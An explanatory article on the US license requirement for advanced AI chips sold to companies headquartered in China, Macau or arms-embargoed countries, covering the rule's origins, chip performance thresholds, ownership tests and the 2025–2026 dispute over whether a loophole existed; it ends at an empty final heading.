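# The US license requirement for advanced chips sold to companies headquartered in China or Macau

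## Why the United States began to regulate by headquarters

The United States controls sales of the most powerful AI chips partly by where the chips go and partly by who is buying them. Since November 17, 2023, sellers have needed a US government license to supply these chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips are delivered to Singapore or Frankfurt. The requirement also applies to a company whose ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its chain of ownership, is headquartered in one of those places. This "headquarters rule" comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods and on "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses). On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that the rule still applies, in guidance discussed in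 the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS's first controls on AI chips, issued a year before the headquarters rule, depended on the country of delivery, so a Chinese company could legally get around them through a foreign subsidiary.

### What a license requirement reaches

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list the goods, software and technology it controls and set out which transactions need its permission, called a license. The EAR also set in advance the policy BIS will follow when it reviews applications for each type of transaction. Under a "presumption of denial", an applicant should expect a refusal. Under a "presumption of approval", BIS will normally grant the license, and the requirement mainly serves to inform the government about the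 deal.

The license requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a single foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) interprets "transfer" broadly. In the preamble to the rule that created the headquarters requirement, it rejected a commenter's argument that sending an item out for repair should not count, and added that even handing an item to another firm for storage is a change of user. A Singapore distributor can therefore need a US license to sell chips to a Singapore data center, even though the chips never leave the country.

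Factories outside the United States make many of the chips in question. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) explains that the foreign direct product rules determine whether a foreign-produced item falls under the EAR. Roughly, a chip from a Taiwanese factory falls under the EAR if the factory made it with certain US technology, software or equipment, and if it is going to a destination or customer that the relevant rule names. A foreign-made chip needs no license under the EAR if it falls outside these rules and contains too little US content to be covered on that basis.

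### The October 2022 controls

On October 7, 2022, BIS released a rule requiring licenses to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Nvidia's A100 as an example of a targeted chip. The A100 was then a standard chip for training AI models. The same package covered supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips.

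In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to Macau because Macau is a Special Administrative Region of China and goods sent there might end up on the mainland. BIS restated these reasons in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The rules name Macau separately because it has its own line in the EAR's country tables.

Chipmakers adapted quickly to the export controls. Facing the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, Nvidia altered the A100 and its successor, the H100, and renamed the altered chips for Chinese customers, according to Hetzner (2023) in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*. BIS responded in October 2023 by changing the technical thresholds. But no new threshold would have stopped Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, which required no change to the chips.

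### The subsidiary gap

In mid-2023, a supplier that wanted to ship A100 servers to a cloud company in Shanghai needed a license and had little hope of getting one. It could ship them to the company's subsidiary in Singapore without a license, because the October 2022 rule covered shipments to China and applied regardless of who owned the buyer. The subsidiary could not legally send the hardware on to Shanghai without a license, but the parent company's engineers could log in from Shanghai and train their models on it.

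Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies could lawfully buy the restricted chips, and a Reuters report carried by the Malay Mail (2023) on October 13 said they had "unfettered access" to them. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the administration was looking for a way to close this gap. Greg Allen of CSIS said that Chinese firms were "absolutely" buying chips for data centers abroad, and pointed to Singapore as a hub for cloud computing. There was also concern about smuggling, as Reuters had found barred chips on sale in Shenzhen's electronics markets that June. Experts told Reuters that the United States would struggle to police what a foreign subsidiary did with its hardware.

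Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said in the same report, "We don't actually know how big a problem this is." Nobody quoted in the report said how many chips were involved or named a Chinese buyer.

An earlier story, a Financial Times investigation of March 2023, does name companies: iFlytek, a voice-recognition firm, and SenseTime, a face-recognition firm. Both had been on a US blacklist since 2019, so they had trouble buying American technology well before the chip controls. *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that iFlytek was paying other companies for access to A100s and that SenseTime was buying hardware through subsidiaries that the US rules did not cover. SenseTime said that it complied with international trade standards. The passage of the original quoted in Slashdot's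 *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* places the subsidiaries "in China". The SenseTime case is therefore evidence that a control aimed at one legal entity can miss its affiliates, which is the same weakness in a different setting, but not that SenseTime bought chips through Singapore or anywhere else abroad.

### What BIS said in October 2023

BIS announced the headquarters-based license requirement on October 17, 2023, and published it in the Federal Register eight days later. BIS wrote that "credible open source reporting" had identified Chinese companies using foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and "accessing and operating datacenters located outside of the PRC" that contained such chips. It named no company and cited no article. It also said that public comments and the intelligence community had informed its review of the 2022 controls,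 so it may have had evidence it did not publish. BIS publicly established that the practice existed, but not how widespread it was.

BIS justified the restriction on military grounds. It said that advanced chips are used to train the most capable AI models, and that those models can help to design weapons of mass destruction and speed up planning and decisions in war. It listed the applications that concerned it most, including unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks. BIS linked these concerns to what it described as China's goal of surpassing the military capability of the United States and its allies, citing the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment of February 2023.

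The concern about military use extends to a commercial cloud company in Singapore because of what US officials call military-civil fusion, a Chinese government strategy that, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "deliberately blurs the lines between commercial sectors and military programs". BIS also cited the Chinese government's power to demand information and assistance from companies, and told one commenter that the strategy had made it much harder for exporters to identify transactions that would serve only civilian ends. If a seller cannot tell a civilian use from a military one, a rule based on use will not do much good, but a rule based on who controls the buyer might. BIS did not put the argument quite this way, but something like it is needed to explain why a concern about hypersonic missiles led to a rule based on corporate headquarters.

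A commenter disputed the premise, telling BIS that Chinese military systems run mainly on older, less sophisticated chips that China makes for itself. BIS replied that certain Chinese weapons might not depend on the most advanced chips, but that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design did. A June 2022 CSET study, cited in the Malay Mail report, gives BIS some support. CSET looked at 97 individual AI chips that the Chinese military sought through tenders over eight months in 2020, and found that US companies had designed nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the Chinese military wanted American AI chips when it could get them. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, which take far more than 97 chips to train.

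### A rule for places and a rule for companies

BIS set two license requirements, one based on where the chips are going and the other on where the company buying them is headquartered. Both rely on the EAR's country groups, which are a few lists of countries.

Country Group D lists countries that concern the US government, with a numbered column for each type of concern. D:1 covers national security, and D:4 covers the spread of missile technology. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo and follows the State Department's list. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* (2023), a law firm's summary, counted 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Venezuela. Group A lists partners. Column A:5 contains close allies such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and gets the most favorable treatment under the EAR, according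 to the National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026). A:6 is a second tier of partners that includes Israel, Singapore and Taiwan.

The destination-based layer of the 2023 rule required a license for sales to any country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. The 2022 rule had required one for China and Macau. Israel, for example, was exempt because it is in group A as well as group D. BIS was concerned that chips sold to the newly covered countries might be diverted to China, and it was especially concerned about countries with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. According to the Malay Mail report, the US government had already told Nvidia and its rival AMD in August 2023 to restrict shipments to some countries in the Middle East, and the October rule was expected to apply the same terms to every seller. BIS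 reviewed applications for most buyers in D:1 and D:4 countries with a presumption of approval.

The headquarters rule applies to companies and covers the rest of the world. It requires a license when the seller knows that the chips are going to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that without the rule, such companies could set up "cloud or data servers in other countries" and continue training their models there. The regulation's only example of such a buyer is a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China and operating in another country.

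The headquarters rule does not apply in a country such as Saudi Arabia, because every buyer there already needs a license. Headquarters still matter when BIS reviews the application. If the buyer has a Chinese parent, BIS applies a presumption of denial instead of a presumption of approval. For the most powerful data-center chips, the October 2023 rule worked as follows.

| Where the chips go | Buyer with no headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country | Buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
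|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other D:5 countries | License needed, presumption of denial | License needed, presumption of denial |
| D:1 and D:4 countries outside A:5 and A:6, such as Saudi Arabia | License needed, presumption of approval | License needed, presumption of denial |
| Everywhere else, such as Singapore, Malaysia or Japan | No license needed under either layer | License needed under the headquarters rule, presumption of denial |

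The line between the second and third rows matters most for AI data centers. In 2023, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam were above it, under the destination-based requirement. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan were below it, and none of them appears in group D of the country tables in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. The headquarters rule was the only one of the two layers that required a license to ship Nvidia's best chips to a Chinese-owned data center in those four countries, while a local or American company there could order the same chips without a license.

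In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the United Arab Emirates from Country Group D:4 to A:5, but chip sales to the country are still restricted. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's note, the same rule created a separate system for advanced chips there, under which BIS approves individual companies.

BIS could also have closed the subsidiary gap by requiring a license for every advanced chip sold anywhere, but that would have put ordinary sales to Japanese or German companies into the licensing queue. BIS told commenters that it preferred focused controls, even if they were more complex, because they did not interfere with civilian trade. The headquarters rule fits that preference, but it requires sellers to find out who owns their customers.

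The headquarters rule applies only to items that fall under the EAR, and a chip made in Taiwan for delivery to Malaysia might not have. So BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to transactions anywhere in the world in which one party is a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Within weeks, the research firm Rhodium Group wrote in *All In* (2023) that the altered chips Nvidia had made for China, the A800 and H800, "appear to now be banned for all Chinese entities and their subsidiaries".

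A Chinese company that rents computing time in someone else's data center receives no chips, and the new rules did not restrict access to US cloud services. Reuters' *US tackles loopholes in curbs on AI chip exports to China* had reported in October 2023 that the rules would probably leave such access alone. BIS wrote that it shared the concern about rented computing and asked cloud providers to comment on what it should do.

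## Which chips and companies need a license

An exporter of AI chips first checks whether the chip is powerful enough to be covered. If it is, the exporter has to find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The 2023 text gives formulas and thresholds for the chip test but does not define the key terms of the company test.

### Measuring the chip

Every item on the US control list has a classification number, and the number for advanced AI chips is 3A090. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security split 3A090 into two tiers. 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, and 3A090.b covers weaker chips that a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. A chip's tier depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density.

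TPP measures computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is the basic arithmetic of neural networks. The industry counts that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length puts the different speeds on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or with 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest one counts.

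Nvidia's data sheet for the A100 lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. BIS does not count the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it so that buyers could not get around the TPP threshold by combining a larger number of smaller chips. The area includes only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) with modern "non-planar" transistors. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023), exporters must count the whole of a logic die, including any memory built into it, and every layer of stacked logic, but not separate memory chips or dies with older transistors. Without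 this exclusion, a designer could have lowered the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors to the package to increase the area.

For chips that their makers design or market for data centers, the 2023 thresholds work out as follows.

| TPP | In 3A090.a | In 3A090.b | Outside 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | At any density | – | – |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Density below 1.6 |
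| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Density of 5.92 or more | Density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Density below 3.2 |
| Below 1,600 | – | – | At any density |

The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 6.04, so the chip meets both alternative tests for 3A090.a. Cutting its performance by 4 percent would move it into 3A090.b. Nvidia would have to cut performance by just over half to take the chip out of 3A090 altogether without changing the die.

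Chips for other markets, such as gaming, fall under 3A090 only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Servers and circuit boards that contain controlled chips fall under a separate classification, 4A090, and BIS added nine ".z" entries for products that also belong in another category, such as encryption equipment. The headquarters rule covers all of these, so a seller cannot avoid it by building the chip into a server.

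### Finding the headquarters

The rule applies if a company has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. An order from the Malaysian branch of a company headquartered in Shenzhen needs a license, even if an American group owns the company. An order from a company headquartered in Singapore also needs a license if the company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, however many holding companies are in between.

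The 2023 rule defined neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent". A company's headquarters could be where it is registered, where it has its head office, or where its executives run the business. These are often different places for Chinese technology companies, many of which have a parent registered in the Cayman Islands and managers in Beijing or Hangzhou. A test based on registration would miss those companies, and BIS is unlikely to have meant that, since it wrote the rule to catch Chinese cloud companies operating abroad. The rule also does not say which country counts when the head office is in one and most of the management is in another. For "ultimate parent", it gives no ownership percentage and does not explain how to treat a joint venture that a Chinese and a Malaysian company own equally, or a founder who holds a minority of the shares and a majority of the votes.

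In the same document, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public to comment on how the two terms were defined and on whether exporters could get the information they needed to establish a foreign company's status. In the FAQs that BIS published that December, the answer that mentions these buyers only repeats the terms and adds "wherever located". BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published two and a half years after the rule took effect, also uses both terms without defining them.

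Hong Kong has the same license requirements as China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule*. That answer is about shipments, but BIS probably treats companies headquartered in Hong Kong as Chinese too, since it would be odd to apply a different rule to headquarters.

BIS has written a more exact test for the Entity List, the US government's main export blacklist. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule (Federal Register, 2025), which extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company in which they own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. BIS adds their stakes together. Before the rule, the restrictions did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed it too. BIS took the 50 percent threshold from the Treasury Department's sanctions rules, which many exporters already follow.

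Suppose that two blacklisted Chinese companies own 30 and 25 percent of a data center operator in Malaysia, and Malaysian investors own the rest. The Affiliates Rule's restrictions apply to the operator because the two Chinese stakes add up to 55 percent. It is unclear whether the headquarters rule applies, because neither Chinese company is obviously the operator's ultimate parent. If one Chinese company that is not on the blacklist owned the whole operator, the headquarters rule would apply but the Affiliates Rule would not.

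The Affiliates Rule is suspended until January 10, 2027. BIS first suspended it for a year in November 2025, then prolonged the suspension in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). For AI chips, the suspension makes little difference to wholly owned foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, because the headquarters rule covers them anyway. It matters more for joint ventures like the one in Malaysia.

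### What the exporter has to know

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2023 that the requirement depends on the seller's "knowledge" of the buyer at the time of the export or transfer. Under the EAR, knowledge includes not only certainty but also awareness of a high probability, which BIS can infer if a company deliberately avoids finding out the facts. A seller who honestly does not know that a customer has a Chinese parent is therefore in a better position than one who deliberately did not ask. The Affiliates Rule is stricter. According to the Federal Register, exporters have an "affirmative duty" to determine who owns the other parties, and BIS can hold them liable for a violation even if they did not know about it.

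BIS also publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that an exporter has to resolve before shipping. The 2023 rule added five. Four concern customers that make or plan to make advanced chips or supercomputers, or that supply companies involved with supercomputers. The fifth applies to chip factories. If a customer headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory should assume the chip probably needs a license unless the factory can show otherwise. It can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of its manufacturing process. In January 2025, BIS added further measures for these factories, including better reporting on newer customers that might divert chips.

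None of the five red flags helps a distributor work out whether a new data center company in Kuala Lumpur has a parent in China. The seller has only BIS's general "Know Your Customer" guidance, which in practice means checking company registers and ownership databases and questioning the customer. The Affiliates Rule has more specific instructions for blacklisted owners. An exporter who knows a customer has such owners but cannot determine how much they own must resolve the question, apply for a license or find an exception that covers the sale. A significant minority stake or overlapping board members is also a red flag. A careful chip seller could sensibly follow the same instructions when checking for a Chinese parent.

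The 2023 rule made it easier for sellers further down the supply chain to know which US rules apply to an item. US exporters must put the item's classification on the commercial invoice, including whether a chip is 3A090.a or 3A090.b. Suppliers can also give their customers a signed certificate stating that an item would fall under US rules if it went to certain places or companies. The certificate is voluntary, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it does not replace the exporter's own checks.

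### What happens to an application

License applications for buyers covered by the headquarters rule face a presumption of denial. An exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) allows sales of some chips without an application. It covers data center chips in 3A090.b, and chips in 3A090.a that their makers did not design or market for data centers, such as the most powerful gaming cards. It does not cover data center chips in 3A090.a, which AI companies want most, and nobody may use it for sales to military users.

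The exporter notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) at least 25 days before the first shipment, giving the chip's TPP and density, the parties, the quantity and value, and the expected use. BIS and other agencies then decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a license. The December 2023 FAQs confirm that the procedure applies to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever the companies are located. BIS declined to publish a list of eligible chips because it considers the buyer, quantity and intended use as well as the chip itself.

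The US-China Business Council, a trade group for American companies that do business with China, asked BIS to clarify whether a notification for a parent company also covers its subsidiaries. The FAQs allow only one end user per notification, which suggests that each subsidiary needs its own. In April 2024 BIS moved the sales that need no notification into a separate exception and kept NAC for those that do.

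BIS estimated that the 2023 rule would produce 3,000 NAC notifications and 200 license applications a year. Few companies will apply for a license when BIS has told them to expect a refusal.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. The TPP limit is more than four times the threshold for 3A090.a, so the policy covers chips much more powerful than the A100.

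To meet the conditions, the exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay any order from a US customer, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples of the chips. The exporter also has to list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company is in one of them.

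This change applies only to exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security expressly kept the presumption of denial for buyers elsewhere with a Chinese headquarters or parent. It added a reference to case-by-case review to § 744.23, which contained the headquarters rule in 2023, but only for applications that meet the same criteria, including the buyer's location.

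A company in Shanghai can get case-by-case review for H200s it wants to install there, while its subsidiary in Singapore faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. This is the reverse of the problem BIS set out to solve in 2023, and BIS did not explain the difference. The testing requirement cannot be the whole reason, since a US laboratory could also test chips bound for Singapore.

### Three orders under the 2023 text

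Take an order for servers with A100 chips, for delivery in Singapore.

A seller needs a license to supply servers containing A100 chips, which fall under 3A090.a, to the Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing, because the buyer's ultimate parent is in a Country Group D:5 country. The seller should expect the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to refuse the license. The seller can't use License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), because the A100 is a data center chip. If the subsidiary ordered 3A090.b chips instead, the seller could notify BIS under NAC and might be able to ship after 25 days.

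In the second case, the buyer is a data center company with a Singaporean headquarters and Singaporean owners, and it plans to rent the servers to the company in Beijing. The seller needs no license under the headquarters rule, even if it knows about the plan, because the chips go to a Singaporean company and stay with it. There is some room for doubt, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counted the "end-user" among the parties whose headquarters matter in a note to the extended foreign direct product rule, and one might argue that a customer who rents the whole machine is its end user. But BIS would have had little reason to request comments on rented computing if it thought it had already covered the practice. If the Beijing company instead bought the servers and paid the data center company to house them, it would be the purchaser, and the seller would need a license.

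The third buyer is an AI company that Chinese founders started in Beijing and later moved to Singapore. The founders' nationality doesn't matter under the rule. If the company now has its real head office in Singapore and no parent in China, the seller needs no license. If the founders set up a Singapore company but kept the Beijing company as its owner, the first case applies. The answer is less clear if the company has a Singaporean parent and address but most of its executives and engineers still work in Beijing. The 2023 text doesn't settle whether such a company is "headquartered" in Singapore. A cautious seller would ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a license rather than rely on the address.

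### Is the company test too easy to get around?

The third order shows why one might call the company test vague and easy to avoid by restructuring. A Chinese company can change its headquarters without changing its owners, staff or customers, and exporters have little official guidance on how much of the company has to move for the change to count. BIS acknowledged a similar problem when it justified the Affiliates Rule partly by citing the risk that blacklisted companies would create new foreign companies to avoid the restrictions.

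Vague rules can also discourage lawful trade. A commenter on the October 2022 controls told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that companies unsure of the rules would "over-comply" and refuse legitimate sales. BIS replied that it did not accept that only a handful of experts could understand the rules, and that it was simplifying them. It did replace an ambiguous calculation in the chip test with total processing performance (TPP), but its reply doesn't help anyone trying to identify a company's headquarters.

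A Chinese company could evade a 50 percent ownership test by keeping a 49 percent stake and finding a friendly local investor for the rest, which is presumably why BIS made significant minority stakes a red flag in the Affiliates Rule. Because "headquartered" is undefined, companies have no such threshold to stay just below, and BIS can argue later that a move was only on paper. That argument would be strongest against a large cloud company with most of its staff and customers in China, and much weaker against a start-up with forty employees, which can actually move to Singapore in a few months.

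## The dispute over whether the rule was in force, and its enforcement

For the most powerful chips, the headquarters rule was a separate requirement for only fourteen months before BIS made it part of a much larger rule in January 2025. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the larger rule. For the next year, exporters, lawyers and even officials in the same administration disagreed about whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a license to buy Nvidia's best chips.

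### How the AI Diffusion Rule absorbed the requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a license to send 3A090.a chips, or servers containing them, to any buyer in any country, but it made exceptions. Buyers in 18 partner countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally still buy without a license if they certified that they met certain conditions and had no headquarters or ultimate parent outside that group and the United States. In most of the rest of the world, small orders needed only a notice to BIS, and BIS would approve larger ones until the country had used up a quota of computing power. The rule didn't change the strict controls on China and the other D:5 countries.

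A worldwide license requirement also covers Chinese-owned buyers, so a separate requirement for them becomes redundant. BIS moved the headquarters requirement for ".a" chips out of § 744.23 of the EAR and into the new worldwide requirement in § 742.6. It did not move the requirement for the weaker ".b" chips, which had no worldwide requirement. After the change, the control list required a license for 3A090.a chips "to or within any destination worldwide", with no mention of headquarters.

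The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply. That May, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also promised a regulation formally rescinding the rule and, later, a replacement, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), a note from the law firm Holland & Knight. BIS published neither for a year and a half. Hawkins reported for Bloomberg in June 2026 that BIS had twice drafted rules that would have settled the question (*Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*).

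The EAR therefore contained a worldwide requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce, and § 744.23 no longer contained the older requirement for the most powerful chips. Most people in the industry understood that BIS would keep enforcing the destination-based controls that had applied to 45 countries since 2023. Hawkins found that BIS had said nothing about Chinese-owned buyers in other countries.

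### BIS's answer of May 31, 2026

On Friday, May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. According to Hawkins, it was written by people outside the administration. It argued that loopholes in the rules had left Chinese firms free to buy even the best AI chips. BIS replied that Sunday with a page of guidance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it had been asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for ".a" chips, and that "the answer is yes." It described its May 2025 announcement as a decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements". The headquarters requirement dated from November 2023, and moving it to another section had not made it new. BIS would not enforce the worldwide requirement for buyers, but only if they had no headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau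 or a D:5 country.

Under the 2023 text, the requirement depended on what the seller knew about the buyer. In the guidance, BIS stated the requirement for ".a" chips without mentioning knowledge, and § 742.6 is mostly a list of items and destinations, for which a seller's state of mind doesn't usually matter. If BIS now applies the requirement regardless of knowledge, an honest mistake about a customer's parent is no longer a complete defense. BIS did not say whether it intended this change.

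BIS also made an allowance for data centers that already had the chips. "Bona fide operators" whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR do not have to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing the chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". BIS probably chose these verbs because a general prohibition elsewhere in the EAR forbids anyone to use, store or service an item while knowing that someone broke the rules in supplying it. Without the allowance, a data center that learned from the guidance that its servers had needed a license might have had to switch them off.

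Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS neither defined "bona fide operators" nor gave a date for further guidance. It is also unclear whether Chinese-owned operators can qualify, even though theirs were the purchases in question. Suppose a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary bought servers with Blackwell chips, one of Nvidia's most advanced families, in late 2025 from a distributor that had no license. On BIS's account, the sale was illegal. The subsidiary might therefore not be "otherwise engaged in activities consistent with the EAR", since it took part in an illegal sale. Alternatively, the word "otherwise" might exclude that sale, so that BIS would consider only what the subsidiary has done since. The allowance does not cover the distributor, and BIS pointed such sellers to its voluntary self-disclosure procedure.

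### Was there a gap?

BIS has maintained that there was never a loophole. A BIS official told Hawkins that any company that had shipped AI chips to a Chinese firm without a license, even before the guidance, had violated US export controls. Nvidia publicly took a similar position. A spokesperson called the loophole a "social media story" and said that Nvidia's partners had always acted as though it did not exist.

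At least some other Trump officials disagreed, believing that BIS's decisions of May 2025 had made such sales legal until the guidance came out. Some export control practitioners privately said the same, as did Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, in public. On the day of the guidance, Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters quoted McGuire's post that a loophole had let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Blackwell chips without a license and was "a HUGE problem". Reuters itself described the guidance as a move to close a "potential loophole".

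BIS has the better argument on the text, because nobody had repealed the worldwide requirement and a rule that covers every buyer covers Chinese ones. In May 2025, BIS changed only what it promised about enforcement, and even that promise had a weak legal basis. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the 2025 announcement was itself a "rule" that could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt expect the decision to have little practical effect, since GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. But the decision does weaken the argument that a press release had suspended part of the EAR.

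The gap reading also implies that a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a license for the weaker ".b" chips but not for the strongest ones. This is because the requirement for ".b" chips was never removed from § 744.23. It is hard to believe that BIS intended this result.

But exporters had to rely on what BIS told them, and on that point the gap reading is stronger. BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule that now contained the requirement, then took a year to explain which part it had meant to keep. A distributor facing a penalty for a sale in December 2025 would probably argue that it had no fair warning. That argument would be stronger if BIS had confirmed the gap in writing. The memo claimed, without offering evidence, that BIS had done so in a spring 2026 advisory opinion to a company. The BIS official told Hawkins that this was false. When asked whether BIS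 had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

The dispute matters less for Nvidia than for the companies that build its chips into servers. Nvidia and AMD are subject to separate controls on sales to Chinese customers anywhere. An Nvidia official told Freifeld and Potkin that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because the Commerce Department had imposed a license requirement on it by letter. A server maker has no such letter unless BIS sends it one, and most of the hardware reaches customers as servers.

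The memo also described a second gap, in the checks that chip factories must make before they produce advanced chips for a new customer. BIS never suspended those checks, but Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that BIS had arguably nullified them because they depended on the AI Diffusion Rule for a "crucial legal hook". The worry was that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could lawfully make advanced chips for a Chinese company. In 2024 it had made millions of processors for a customer that passed them to Huawei. BIS also denied that this gap existed, but the May guidance did not address it.

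### The 18-month figure

Press accounts disagree about how long the supposed gap lasted. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) put it at "roughly 18 months following the Trump administration's May 2025 decision", but the article appeared on June 6, 2026, before 18 months had passed. BIS's dates give a little over twelve months, from the announcement in May 2025 to the guidance of May 31, 2026. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* called the loophole "year-old", which is consistent with those dates.

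Counting from the AI Diffusion Rule's effective date would add four months, which still falls short of 18. That date is also the wrong starting point, because nobody had to comply with the rule's changes before May 15, 2025, and nobody had yet suggested that BIS would drop them. The 18-month figure may come from Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim. News On AIR's *US Senators raise concern over AI chip export control loopholes benefiting China* (2026) reported their complaint that the administration had failed to update the export rules over the past 18 months. That period, which began roughly when the AI Diffusion Rule came out, is how long the administration had gone without writing a new rule.

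### What Chinese companies bought

One unnamed chip industry source, whom Freifeld and Potkin describe as having deep knowledge of the supply chain, put the sales at hundreds of thousands of chips. McGuire thought Chinese companies had been buying "very likely at scale". Hawkins, writing five days later with sources inside the administration, reported that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened.

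Tech Times was more definite, reporting that Chinese companies had set up subsidiaries across the region, which then bought or received advanced chips. But it named no buyer, seller or shipment, and it wrongly attributed a sentence by Rosenbaum and Levitt to BIS, so its account shouldn't carry much weight.

Alibaba is the only Chinese buyer that Hawkins connects with paperwork. Some companies kept applying for licenses to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, so at least some sellers thought the rule still applied. We can learn little from this about sellers who had already decided that the rule didn't apply, since they would have had no reason to seek a license.

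Politicians reacted more strongly to the guidance than lawyers did. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of a House panel on China, praised BIS for closing the loophole, while Warren and Kim said the administration's policies might have "inadvertently allowed" the chips to reach Chinese companies. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the global chip supply chain. Trade lawyers and industry insiders told Liu (2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*) that the practical effects could be much more limited, because the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction. Rosenbaum and Levitt advised sellers not to treat the non-enforcement policy as a "blanket safe harbor" and to check their customers' corporate structure and headquarters.

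### Where the requirement is now

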